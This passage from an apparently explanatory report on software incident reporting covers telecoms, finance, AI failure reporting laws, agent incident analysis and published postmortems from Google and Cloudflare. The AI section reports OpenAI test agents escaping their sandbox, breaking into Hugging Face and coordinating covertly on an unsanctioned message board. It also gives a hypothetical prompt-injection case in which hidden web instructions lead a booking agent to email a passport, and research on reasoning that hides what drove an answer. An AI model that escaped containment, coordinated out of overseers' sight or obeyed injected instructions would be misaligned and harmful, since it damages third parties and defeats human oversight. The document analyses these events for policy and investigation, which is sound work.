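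The figures do match the medical recalls in showing that changes are dangerous. In 2024 a faulty change caused an average loss of 18 million user hours, about three times as many as a bug. Operators often install a change across a whole network within a short time, which could explain the difference. The share of incidents caused by faulty changes may be falling. It was a fifth in 2018, according to ENISA's *Annual Report Telecom Security Incidents 2018* (2019), and 15 percent in both 2023 and 2024, though the reporting rules changed in between.

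The main categories in these statistics hide much of software's role, because national authorities classify some faulty updates as system failures and others as human errors. In 2024 human error accounted for 402 million lost user hours, and 341 million of those involved a faulty software change. Better testing of updates or a slower rollout could have prevented much of the damage, but a reader who saw only the main categories might conclude that operators needed more careful staff.

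### First figures from finance and essential services

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) took effect on 17 January 2025. The European Supervisory Authorities, the three EU bodies that coordinate financial regulation, published the first-year results in their *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026). Firms reported 3,383 major incidents, or 0.18 per firm. Banks averaged 0.57, but they had been reporting similar incidents since 2018 and customers quickly notice when their services fail, so the higher figure does not mean that their software is worse.

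Each affected firm files its own report, so one failure at a shared supplier can produce dozens. A breakdown in the eurozone's central payment system in February and a power cut in Spain and Portugal in April both caused jumps in the monthly count. The total is therefore a reasonable measure of disruptions to firms but a poor measure of system failures. If every report about the same original failure carried a shared identifier, analysts could count both.

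The regulators also excluded about 15 percent of the incidents firms had notified them of, because they had not received a final report by 5 February 2026. This avoided counting incidents that firms might later downgrade, but it may also have removed some of the most complicated failures, if those took longest to explain.

According to Pillsbury, a law firm, system failures made up 51 percent of the incidents, external events 27 percent and payment-related incidents 18 percent. ESMA's *ESAs publish the first report on DORA major ICT-related incidents* puts the share related to cybersecurity at 10 percent. "System failure" can include broken hardware, so the share due to software is unclear. The share of attacks is similarly low in the telecoms data, where malicious acts, many of them arson or cable cutting, caused 8 percent of incidents in 2024. In both industries, a duty to report only cyberattacks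 would miss most of the major failures.

ENISA's public database, which combines reports from NIS2 and earlier laws, seems to contradict this. It lists 1,954 reports for 2025, including 857 on significant incidents. Reporters gave malicious action as a cause in 941 of the 1,954 reports, or 48 percent, compared with 31 percent in 2024. Reports of system failures fell from 753 in 2024 to 447 in 2025, while reporters gave the cause as unknown in 473 cases, a category with no entries in earlier years.

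In *Incident Reporting* (2026), Otmar Lendl of CERT.at, Austria's national computer emergency team, judged these statistics unfit for making decisions. The database mixes reports collected under different laws, and countries may apply the rules differently. A small country with a low reporting threshold could outweigh several large ones. The number of reports from each country may also jump when its NIS2 law takes effect, and those dates differ between countries. Lendl suggested counting months from the start of each country's law, which would separate the law's effect from any real change in incidents.

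By June 2026, ENISA's database contained 898 significant incidents for the first quarter of the year, six times as many as in the first quarter of 2025 and more than in the whole of that year. The spread of NIS2 is a more likely explanation than a sixfold drop in the dependability of Europe's essential services, which almost certainly did not happen. But outsiders cannot check this because ENISA does not publish the figures by country.

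### How reporting rules go wrong

Voluntary reports are a biased sample. CERT.at found that Austria's voluntary reports involved malicious activity much more often than its mandatory ones. A firm under attack can get help and warn others by reporting, whereas a firm that broke its own system with a bad update may only embarrass itself. Analysts who combine voluntary and mandatory reports will therefore tend to overestimate the share of incidents that are attacks.

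Mandatory reporting reduces this bias, but firms usually decide for themselves whether an event qualifies. The National Research Council committee expected that if customers demanded defect rates, firms would carefully redefine what counts as a defect. A firm can also inflate the figures by misreading a rule. One firm applied DORA's criteria differently from others for much of 2025, which raised the total for its whole sector.

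A reporting trigger is harder to manipulate if outsiders can check it. The FCC's main threshold of 900,000 user-minutes covers a 30-minute outage that affects 30,000 users or a three-hour outage that affects 5,000. But measures of downtime miss failures in which the program keeps running and gives wrong answers, such as a payroll system that underpays 30,000 people. A general duty to report software failures would need a second trigger based on harm, such as injuries or money lost, which firms could dispute more easily.

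Confidentiality encourages candour but can hide the information other users need most. ENISA removes the names of operators and countries from its public data. The remaining detail is enough to count causes, but a second operator can't learn from it that the same version of the same router software has just failed elsewhere. For a systematic fault, the product and version matter more than who was using it. The FDA's public reports name the product and leave out the patient, which is closer to what is needed for software.

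Naming the product can identify the operator if only one company uses it, and can help attackers if the fault is also a security hole. Public databases of security vulnerabilities usually wait for a fix before they publish details, so that attackers can't use them. Regulators could do the same with other software faults, but they would have to limit the wait, because otherwise a manufacturer could keep a fault secret indefinitely by never fixing it.

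Near misses are the hardest events to collect. The European telecoms data for 2024 include only one, and ENISA's wider database has 89 for 2025, fewer than 5 percent of its reports. Reporting near misses is voluntary under NIS2, but the FDA requires manufacturers to report a malfunction that hurt nobody if a recurrence would be likely to cause death or serious injury. This rule lets the FDA act before anyone is hurt, but it relies on manufacturers to judge what is likely, and it adds to the two million reports that someone has to sort.

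A legal duty to report every near miss is probably worth the burden for software that can kill. For other software, the reports would include every faulty update that engineers withdrew before customers noticed, and the serious cases would be hard to find among them. A confidential voluntary scheme like aviation's would suit these near misses better, provided that nobody used its totals to measure how often software nearly fails.

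## Reporting failures of AI systems

A report on an ordinary software failure can usually state what the program should have done, which version was running and what input it received. For an AI system, any of these may be unknown.

### Why an AI failure is harder to record

An AI model's behaviour comes mostly from training data, not from rules a programmer wrote, so there is often no exact specification to judge it against. A payroll program that underpays someone has plainly failed, but it is less clear whether an AI summary of a patient's notes has failed if it omits an old allergy to a drug nobody plans to prescribe.

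Even when a right answer exists, the developer may promise only an average accuracy. Suppose a program finds 90 percent of strokes on brain scans. One missed stroke is consistent with that figure, as are ten misses in 100 strokes. Twenty or more misses would happen by chance in only about one of every 500 groups of 100 strokes, but nobody would notice the pattern if each doctor regarded a miss as normal and didn't report it.

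Language models can also give different answers to the same question, because they normally choose each word partly at random. Answers can still vary when the randomness is switched off. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab sent one prompt to a model 1,000 times with the randomness off and got 80 different answers. The answers differed because the computers processed requests in batches, and the batch size slightly changed how they rounded numbers. If a prompt produces a dangerous answer once in 50 tries, an investigator needs about 150 tries for a 95 percent chance of seeing it again.

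A company can change a model without renaming it. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) reports that GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from other numbers fell from 84 percent in the March 2023 version to 51 percent in the June version. Software developers can often choose a dated version that stays fixed, but someone using a chat app may see only the general name. Once the company retires a version, outsiders usually can't reproduce its failures.

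The model is also only one part of the product. The business that deploys it may add hidden instructions, filters, a search tool and its own documents. One hospital's app might give a safe drug dose while another's, using the same model, gives a dangerous one because it retrieved an outdated guideline. A report that named only the model would omit the cause of that failure.

### What investigators needed after one crash

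On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, struck her and stopped. It then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, found that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact and had therefore moved the car out of traffic.

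The car's speed record could show that it stopped and moved again, but not why. The software's classification of the crash explained why it moved again. The raw camera images showed that the pedestrian's legs had been visible throughout, so the problem was how the software interpreted the images, not a lack of cameras. Cruise also had to know which cars ran the same software, and it recalled 950 of them for an update.

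The equivalent records for a chatbot that gives a patient the wrong dose would be quite different.

| What investigators need to know | Driverless taxi crash | Chatbot that gives a wrong dose |
|---|---|---|
| What the system received | Camera, radar and laser-scanner recordings | The whole conversation, hidden instructions and retrieved documents |
| What was running | Software and map versions, and the car's settings | Exact model version, settings and filters |
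| How it reached its output | Objects detected, predicted movements and chosen plan | Searches, tool use and any written reasoning |
| What it did | Steering, braking and speed | The answer as the patient saw it |
| What people did | Messages from remote staff, and actions of other road users | Whether a clinician checked the dose, and what the patient took |

Saving the records isn't enough if the company leaves them out of its report. Cruise had video of its robotaxi dragging a pedestrian but did not mention the dragging in its first reports to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. It later paid a $1.5 million penalty to NHTSA and a $500,000 criminal fine for filing a false report.

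### Collections built from the news

Most public collections of AI failures contain few of these details because they rely on journalists. The AI Incident Database, which opened in 2020, accepts submissions from anyone, and most entries link to news articles. Its editors group all the articles about an event under one number, so each event counts once. By 2025 the database held more than 1,000 incidents, including alleged harms and near misses. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth et al., 2024) reviewed more than 750 of them and found that editors often had to work without knowing the cause, the extent of the harm or the technical details.

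The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs a monitor that uses software to find and sort news articles about AI incidents. It can cover far more articles than volunteers could read. But a rise in its monthly count could result from more failures, wider use of AI or more press interest, and the monitor can't distinguish between these causes.

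These collections are still useful to a designer who wants to know whether a particular kind of failure has happened before. Better reporting forms could make them easier to combine with official reports. In 2025 the OECD proposed a common reporting framework with 29 items, seven of them compulsory. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) describes alignment with this framework as one of the EU's aims.

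### What the law requires in December 2026

A legal duty can bring out records that journalists never see, but only if the event meets the law's definition.

| Duty | Status | What triggers a report | Main deadlines | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Began August 2026, but the rules defining the systems it covers start in December 2027 and August 2028 | Death or another serious harm linked to a high-risk system | 2, 10 or 15 days | No routine publication of reports |
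| EU AI Act, Article 55 | In force | A serious incident involving one of the most capable general-purpose models | "Without undue delay" | No routine publication of reports |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Anonymous yearly summary, first due 1 January 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Incidents similar to California's | 72 hours | Yearly reports from a new state office |
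| NHTSA's crash order | Issued June 2021, eased June 2025 | Certain crashes with an automated system on shortly beforehand | 5 days for the most serious crashes; monthly for some others | Individual crash reports, with some details withheld |

Article 73 covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who receives public benefits. The current text, set out in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires the developer to report an incident that directly or indirectly causes death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights; or a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. AI CERTs, a certification company, lists deadlines of two days for widespread infringements and infrastructure failures, ten for deaths and 15 for other serious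 incidents.

This definition leaves out near misses. The word "irreversible" probably also excludes most outages, since engineers usually restore the service. For medical devices, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights, and device law covers injuries and deaths.

Under Article 73, a developer that reports an incident must then investigate it, and must tell the authorities before altering the system in any way that could affect later analysis of the cause. This rule is particularly useful for AI because it bars a developer from quietly replacing the faulty model and leaving investigators to test its successor. The European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), a draft form, also has separate fields for when the incident happened, when someone detected it and when the company realised it had to report it. These dates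 could show how long AI failures go unnoticed.

These rules may produce no reports for some time. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) notes that amendments in July 2026 kept the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026 but postponed the rules that define high-risk systems until December 2027, or until August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as toys and lifts. Article 73 therefore seems to have almost nothing to apply to until then, although this isn't explicit in the Act. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that systems sold before December 2027 won't have to meet the first set of high-risk requirements unless someone substantially modifies them later.

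### Who has reported

The EU's other reporting duty, in Article 55, already applies to developers of general-purpose models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk. They report to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, which gained the power to enforce the duty in August 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

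In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An AI agent carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser. OpenAI reported the break-in to the AI Office, but Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* found that the company had not reported two other incidents. In one, its agents had used a German-language website as an improvised message board. In the other, independent researchers said that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online library of software, and tried to exploit a security hole. OpenAI said the agents had used RubyGems for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the attempted attack.

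The Act does not clearly define how serious an incident must be to require reporting, so OpenAI's silence does not prove that it broke the law. The silence does show how much reporting depends on the company's own judgement. Outsiders revealed the RubyGems incident. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable but that future incidents may not be. The Act excludes testing of models before they go on the market, so a similar escape by an unreleased model might fall outside it. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), lawyers are already disputing the Act's reach in an AI Office investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic, another AI developer.

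By contrast, California officials said the same break-in did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, as Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Most of the law's triggers require death, bodily injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A model that deceives its developer to evade controls can also qualify, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI later asked the state to strengthen the law, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*.

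*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policy and says California must make sure it receives enough information on serious incidents. The law will generate little evidence if it excludes events like the Hugging Face break-in. Outsiders can't tell how many reports California has received, because developers file them confidentially with the state's Office of Emergency Services. The first summary to the legislature is due on 1 January 2027 (State of California, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*). A count of zero would be hard to interpret, because it could mean that nothing serious happened or that the reporting threshold was too high.

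New York and Illinois have also passed laws that include incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed an international agreement that would include disclosure of AI risks and incidents. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) calls it the Manchester Compact and says Britain will promote it during its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. An agreement could be valuable because the same model runs in many countries, and a confidential report in one may never reach regulators in another. But it is still a proposal, and countries would need a common definition of an incident before they could combine their reports.

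### Crashes that anyone can look up

NHTSA's order has produced a far more useful public record than the other reporting requirements. It covers driverless vehicles and systems that steer and brake while a human driver supervises. A company must report certain crashes if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact. The duty to report doesn't depend on whether the system caused the crash, so a company can't avoid reporting by blaming another driver. The AI Act and SB 53 mostly require a report only after someone has linked the AI to the harm.

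The same approach would work less well in medicine. A crash is rare and easy to notice, but many hospital patients deteriorate for reasons unrelated to any device. A duty to report every death after a doctor used an AI tool would make it hard to find the few deaths that the tool helped to cause.

Even a simple reporting trigger doesn't make companies' crash counts comparable. Tesla accounted for 273 of the 392 crashes in the first batch of data on driver-assistance systems that NHTSA published in 2022. Tesla had many such cars on the road, and they could send crash data automatically, while some other carmakers learned of crashes mainly from customers' complaints. Poor monitoring could therefore make a company look safer. NHTSA warns against comparing companies by these totals, which also don't account for how far each company's cars travelled.

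Companies may also ask NHTSA to withhold the software version, the description of the crash, and whether the system was operating in conditions it was designed for. Tesla has usually withheld the description, while Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has usually published it. Engineers outside NHTSA and the company cannot see the withheld details.

### AI medical devices in the FDA's records

The FDA's public database of device reports includes failures of some of the many AI-based medical devices it has authorised. *More than Algorithms* (Lyell et al., 2023) analysed 266 reports from 2015 to 2021. Problems with the AI's input data contributed to 82 percent of the events. People's use of the device, rather than the device itself, was the problem in only 7 percent of reports, but these events were about four times as likely to involve harm. Staff may seldom report their own mistakes unless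 a patient is hurt, so this ratio may overstate the danger of misuse.

*Artificial Intelligence Related Safety Issues Associated with FDA Medical Device Reports* (Handley et al., 2024) examined whether the events in 429 reports on AI devices were related to the AI. It classified 108 reports as potentially related, and 148 did not contain enough information to tell. The share of reports potentially related to the AI could therefore be between 25 and 60 percent. Counting all 429 as AI failures would exaggerate the problem, but counting only those 108 might miss more than half of it.

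Babic and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework for Governing Marketed AI/ML Medical Devices*, studied 823 devices authorised between 2010 and 2023 and found 943 reports linked to them. A handful of devices accounted for nearly all the reports, so most had none. Some devices without reports may have worked well, but others may have failed without anyone reporting it. For example, a doctor who finds a missed tumour a year later may not connect it with the earlier scan.

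Babic and colleagues also found that reports often lacked basic information, such as where the event happened. The form had no suitable place to report problems particular to AI, such as a gradual loss of accuracy as a hospital's patients or scanners come to differ from those in the training data. A single report can rarely reveal such a decline. To find it, someone would have to save the software version, the scan, the AI's result and the eventual diagnosis for many patients, including those for whom the AI was right.

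Recalls cover only problems that someone has recognised. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports 182 recalls affecting 60 of 950 devices. About 43 percent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. This may mean that many faults appear early, but newer devices had not been on the market long enough to have late recalls.

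### What a report on an AI agent should contain

An agent can take hundreds of actions between a request and a failure, so its final output may explain little about why it failed. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposes that companies keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the agent's tools. It divides the possible causes of an incident into the system itself, the circumstances it faced, and errors in how the agent understood or planned its task.

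Suppose an agent booking a trip emails the customer's passport to a stranger because a web page contained hidden instructions to do so. The activity log would show that the agent read the page just before it sent the email. The system documentation would show which model was running and whether it had a filter for such instructions. The record of tools and permissions would show that the agent could send attachments without the customer's approval. These records suggest different remedies. Requiring approval, for example, might prevent the harm even if nobody can make the model ignore every hidden instruction.

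A log for each agent may still not be enough. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in August 2026 that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board before the attack on Hugging Face. An investigator reading one agent's log could have missed how the group worked together. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2024) suggests giving agents identifiers, which could help an investigator connect records from several agents and help a victim find out who was responsible for the agents.

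Logs can also include the reasoning a model writes before it acts, but this is weaker evidence than a record of its actions. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) describes experiments in which researchers added hints to test questions. When a hint influenced Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, the model's written reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. Newer models may do better, but an investigator should still check the reasoning against what the agent did.

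Privacy is the most serious objection to keeping such logs. The logs may contain medical questions, private emails and business secrets, and deleting names doesn't reliably hide who wrote a long conversation. Other people may also demand logs once they exist. In 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that users had deleted, because newspapers suing the company wanted them as evidence. Supporters of logging reply that companies can keep the full logs themselves, delete them after a fixed period and release relevant parts only for an investigation. These limits reduce the risk but don't remove it, so the case for detailed logs is stronger when an agent can move money or change medical records than when it suggests recipes.

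Security raises a similar problem. A log may contain passwords, and a detailed report on a successful attack can teach others to repeat it. Companies can remove passwords before storing a log, and they can send the technical details of an attack to a regulator and publish only a summary. Security researchers often wait for a fix before publishing more, but this works less well when no complete fix exists. Hidden instructions in web pages may remain a threat for years, and companies using agents need to know about them in the meantime.

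Storing text costs little. If each task produces a megabyte of logs, a million tasks produce a terabyte, which costs roughly $20 a month to store at ordinary cloud prices. Video files are much larger, so carmakers have good reason to keep only the footage from around a crash. Staff time is likely to cost more than storage, because someone has to recognise an incident, find the relevant records and explain them. A small company could reasonably keep logs of all its agents' actions but write full reports only on serious failures.

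The AI Act similarly requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, and it requires their developers to keep any logs under their control for at least six months. But these duties have the same postponed starting dates as the rules defining high-risk systems, so the Act won't require logs from most high-risk systems until December 2027.

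## Postmortems inside organisations

The most detailed explanation of a software failure usually comes from the organisation that had it. After restoring service, its engineers write a postmortem, an analysis of what went wrong and what they will change. Companies keep most postmortems private, but a few publish some of theirs.

### How Google's engineers write one

Google's *Postmortem Culture* describes how the company's reliability engineers decide in advance which events require a postmortem. Common triggers are downtime beyond a set threshold, any data loss, a slow repair, a failure that monitoring missed, or an engineer having to reverse a release or reroute traffic. Anyone with a stake in the event can also ask for a postmortem. A Google engineer's slides for the SRE MUC Meetup (2023) also recommend one for near misses, when only luck kept an event from meeting the criteria.

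The team then records what happened. Google's example, which Medrano (2022) reproduces, describes an invented outage of a search engine for Shakespeare's works. The outage lasted 66 minutes and lost about 1.21 billion queries. It was caused by a combination of exceptionally heavy traffic after the discovery of a new sonnet and a fault that used up computing resources when certain searches failed. The example also includes a timeline and a list of follow-up actions, each with a named owner.

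Senior engineers review the draft to check whether the team saved the important data, assessed the full impact, looked deeply enough into the causes and gave the repairs the right priority. The team then circulates the postmortem more widely and adds it to a shared repository. Some teams discuss old postmortems in reading clubs, and new engineers re-enact past outages, ideally with the person who led the original response.

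Google tells people writing postmortems not to blame any person or team, and to assume that everyone acted sensibly on the information they had, because people who expect punishment hide problems and those closest to a failure often know most about it. Aviation's confidential reporting scheme relies on the same reasoning. One Google engineer released an update that took down a critical service, but reversed it immediately and ended the outage after four minutes. Colleagues awarded the engineer two bonuses.

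### Cloudflare's outage of 18 November 2025

Cloudflare's network sits between websites and their visitors, speeding up traffic and filtering out attacks. On 18 November 2025 most of its core traffic stopped flowing, and visitors to many websites saw error pages. Cloudflare (2025) published a long postmortem dated the same day.

The outage began when engineers changed a database's permissions to make it more secure and reliable. The change let queries run under individual accounts instead of a shared one. Every five minutes, a program queried this database for a list of columns and used the result to build a file for Cloudflare's bot detector, a machine-learning model that estimates whether a visitor is a person or an automated program. The query did not specify a database, so under the new permissions it also returned columns from a second, underlying database, which added duplicates to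 the file.

Each entry in the file was a "feature", a trait the model used to score visitors. The software that read the file allowed 200 features and normally used about 60. The faulty file contained more than 200, and the newer version of Cloudflare's traffic software crashed because its code did not handle the resulting error. The older version kept running but gave every visitor a bot score of zero, so websites that blocked suspected bots would have turned away many real people. Cloudflare said the file had doubled in size, but doubling 60 features gives about 120, so the postmortem does not fully explain how the file passed the limit.

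| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11:05 | Engineers change the database permissions |
| 11:28 | Visitors to customers' websites see the first errors |
| 11:31 | An automated test detects the problem |
| 11:35 | Engineers start an incident call |
| 13:05 | A workaround reduces the harm to two services |
| 13:37 | Engineers, now confident that the file is to blame, focus on restoring an earlier copy |
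| 14:24 | They stop the system from making and distributing new files |
| 14:30 | A good file reaches the network, and most traffic recovers |
| 17:06 | All services work normally |

Engineers were updating the database one part at a time, and each new file was good or bad depending on which part had produced it. The network therefore kept recovering and failing again, which made the symptoms confusing. Cloudflare's staff suspected an attack, partly because there had been large attacks recently. The company's public status page, which runs on another firm's computers, happened to go down at the same time.

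### The trouble with a single root cause

Some engineers analyse failures with the Five Whys method, in which they keep asking why until they reach a root cause. For the Cloudflare outage, they might reason that visitors saw errors because the software crashed, that it crashed because the file was too long, and that the file was too long because a query did not name its database. All of this is true, and it suggests correcting the query.

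Other questions about the same outage lead to different remedies: why the software crashed when it could have kept using the previous file, why a bad file could reach every machine within minutes, and why engineers needed two hours to find it. Correcting the query would prevent this failure, while safer handling of bad files would also prevent failures that start in other ways.

Cloudflare's list of follow-up work went beyond the query. Its engineers planned to check internally generated files as strictly as files from users, add more switches for turning features off, stop error reports from overwhelming machines, and review how the core software handles errors. Entropic Thoughts' blog post *Questions for Cloudflare* objected that these changes mostly gave engineers more control, when they had lacked information. They could have restored an older file at any time but did not know they needed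 to.

The post recommends STPA, in which analysts map what each part of a system, including its human operators, controls and what information it receives in return. Readers complained that the post relied on hindsight and expected too much of a preliminary report. Its author replied that noticing the missing information had taken only 20 minutes. The post's criticism seems fair, since engineers took more than two hours to identify the file and less than an hour to restore most traffic.

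In *Brief thoughts on the recent Cloudflare outage* (2025), on the blog Surfing Complexity, software engineer Lorin Hochstein pointed out a different omission. Cloudflare published the code that crashed but did not explain why it had made sense to the programmer who wrote it. Readers may therefore assume that the programmer was careless and that they would never make the same mistake. Perhaps the programmer thought the file could never be too large because only Cloudflare's own systems could produce it. If so, other companies may be relying on similar assumptions. To uncover this kind of reason, someone has to ask about it as well as avoid blame.

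### What other companies can learn from it

A company that sends settings to many machines could learn from Cloudflare's account without knowing a failure rate. It could test how its software handles an oversized file, release new settings gradually, and make sure that customers can still log in during an outage. Many of Cloudflare's customers could not reach their control panel because the login page depended on a tool that had also failed.

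Hochstein could not recall another public postmortem as detailed as Cloudflare's, and The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cloudflare takes down half the internet* called it "great". Companies usually disclose less because each detail gives critics something to attack. Hochstein would like customers to think better of companies that disclose more, which would change this incentive.

Even so, the postmortem lacks most of what a researcher would need to compare Cloudflare with another company. It does not give the number of failed requests, affected customers, or files Cloudflare had distributed without trouble. One file every five minutes makes about 105,000 a year, so a dangerous process could run for years before causing an outage. Cloudflare says no other outage had stopped most of its core traffic in more than six years, but it does not report near misses, such as earlier files that came close to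 the limit, or any standard its engineers followed when writing the software.

The length of the outage is also unclear. According to the postmortem's timeline, most visitors' problems lasted about three hours, from 11:28 to 14:30, but elsewhere in it Cloudflare put the start at 11:20. A month later, Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) gave the duration as about two hours and ten minutes, without explaining the difference. An outside inquiry could ask for the missing information, but readers of a voluntary postmortem have to rely on what the company chooses to include.

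### Whether the promised repairs worked

The November postmortem listed four areas of follow-up work but gave no owners or deadlines. Seventeen days later, on 5 December, Cloudflare had another outage. According to Cloudflare (2025), engineers switched off an internal testing tool while protecting customers from a newly discovered security hole. The change reached the whole network within seconds and triggered a fault that had been in the older traffic software for years. Websites accounting for about 28 percent of Cloudflare's traffic failed for about 25 minutes. The newer software, which had crashed in November, did not have this fault.

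Cloudflare wrote that the changes it planned after its November outage would have helped on December 5, but that it had not finished them. Seventeen days is very little time to rebuild how a global network distributes its settings, so the delay isn't strong evidence that the plan was bad. *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (Hochstein, Surfing Complexity, 2025) argues that we should expect failures from known risks to be common, since large repairs take time and can cause outages themselves.

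One of Cloudflare's repairs caused an outage. In December 2025, under a programme called Code Orange, the company put its repairs ahead of all other work and set a deadline of the end of March. The programme included automating risky manual tasks, such as removing blocks of internet addresses that customers no longer wanted Cloudflare to handle. Tuber and Trumic (2026), in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, explain that the new software sent a request with a missing value. As a result, the server returned every customer's blocks instead of only those awaiting removal, and the software started deleting them all.

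An engineer stopped the program after 50 minutes, when it had withdrawn about 1,100 of 4,306 blocks. The whole incident lasted just over six hours. The program had not reached the other three-quarters or so of the blocks because it worked through them gradually. This gives some support to Cloudflare's plan to make all changes gradually.

On 1 May 2026 Cloudflare announced that Code Orange was complete. Most internal changes to settings now spread in stages, and the system reverses them if it detects problems. Software that can't read a new file usually keeps using the old one. More than 200 staff had practised how to get into essential systems during an outage. Cloudflare said this work would have prevented the November and December outages. This is plausible because the safeguards block the steps that led to each outage, but the announcement includes no comparison of failures before and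 after the changes.

Even a year without another outage as large as November's would be weak evidence that the repairs had worked. If such outages happen on average once every six years, the chance of a year without one is e^(−1/6), or about 85 percent, even if the repairs achieved nothing. It would be much more informative to count the faulty changes that the new system stops each month and measure how far each one spreads before it is stopped.

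Google also credits its postmortems with reducing outages, and claims in a later chapter, also titled *Postmortem Culture*, that avoiding blame makes systems more reliable. It gives no figures for either claim. Google regularly asks its teams whether the process helps them, but this measures their opinion of postmortems, not how often failures recur. Completing the promised work evidently takes effort even at Google, since three employees wrote an article about how to plan and finish it, *Postmortem Action Items* (Lunney, Lueder and Beyer, 2017).

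### A space research centre that kept repeating failures

*Learning From Software Failures*, a study for the 2026 International Conference on Software Engineering, reports interviews with ten engineers at a space research centre. Their department writes flight software and supports about 15 missions. The study compares their answers with five earlier interviews at four other organisations, in defence, healthcare, manufacturing and the car industry.

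None of the ten engineers described a formal process for drawing lessons from failures. Eight said that writing lessons down was informal and left to the individual, and five said that lessons were not documented. The notes were scattered across an issue tracker, meeting minutes, a wiki and other places. The engineers mostly relied on conversation, especially with one senior colleague whom everyone consulted. Six said that people often joined and left teams, and that those who left took their knowledge with them.

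All ten had seen the same kinds of failure recur. The senior engineer recalled a project manager who phoned in tears because a satellite would not start. The engineer recognised the fault, which someone had fixed three months earlier. That failure led to a new testing process. In another case, a team wrote a guideline about a recurring problem, and the problem stopped because newcomers followed the guideline. Such successes were rare and depended on someone taking the initiative.

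Lack of time was the most common explanation. Project budgets also left little money for reviews after a project ended. Some engineers thought that tests, code reviews and coding guidelines made separate lessons unnecessary, although one said that the guidelines ran to 150 to 200 pages and that people seldom consulted them. Several said that the centre's hardware teams were more careful because physical mistakes cost more to fix. But another engineer pointed out that approval for a software update on the space station can take six months to a year.

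The five outside interviews were similar. At a car company, several investigations had found the same root cause, but nobody had made fixing it a priority, so more thorough analysis would not have helped.

The study interviewed only ten people, who were not chosen at random. The lead researcher was an intern at the centre, and two internship advisers suggested whom to interview. Both advisers were also interviewed and are co-authors of the paper. They commented on the findings but did not help collect or code the data. The outside interviewees were part-time master's students and contacts from another internship. People with ties to an employer normally want to make it look good, so the unflattering results are somewhat more believable.

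The larger problem is that the study relies on memory. The researchers did not count repeated failures in the department's records or compare it with a department that held regular postmortems. The engineers they interviewed believed better records would help, but the interviews do not show how many failures those records would prevent. The paper notes that researchers have no established way to measure the value of learning from failures.

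### NASA's little-used database

Writing lessons down does not ensure that anyone reads them. NASA began collecting lessons from its projects on paper in 1992 and moved them to an online database in 1994. In 2001 the General Accounting Office (GAO) surveyed all 192 of NASA's programme and project managers. Only 23 percent had ever entered a lesson, according to Government Executive's *NASA managers not sharing lessons learned, report says* (2002). Managers found the database hard to search, had little time to use it and were reluctant to discuss mistakes. GAO's *NASA: Better Mechanisms Needed for Sharing Lessons Learned* adds that most could not identify a lesson that had helped their project.

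GAO recommended several improvements, including better distribution of lessons. It marked that recommendation as implemented after NASA added an email service that sent users new lessons on subjects they had chosen. A decade later, the NASA Office of Inspector General's *Review of NASA's Lessons Learned Information System* (2012) found that the database was still not working well. It surveyed the managers of 28 projects launched between 2005 and 2011. Sixteen had used the database and 12 had contributed to it. NASA had meanwhile weakened its rules so that, from 2007, managers did not have to record lessons until a project ended.

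Six of NASA's ten centres did not link the lessons to their engineering or management standards, so an engineer could follow a standard without seeing the failures relevant to it. The database cost $782,000 in 2011. The auditors doubted that it was worth the money, but NASA's chief engineer disagreed. More funding did not reliably produce more lessons. Over three years, the Jet Propulsion Laboratory received $70,000 and contributed 35 lessons, while the Glenn Research Center received about $470,000 and contributed five, although Glenn's funding also supported work for the rest of NASA.

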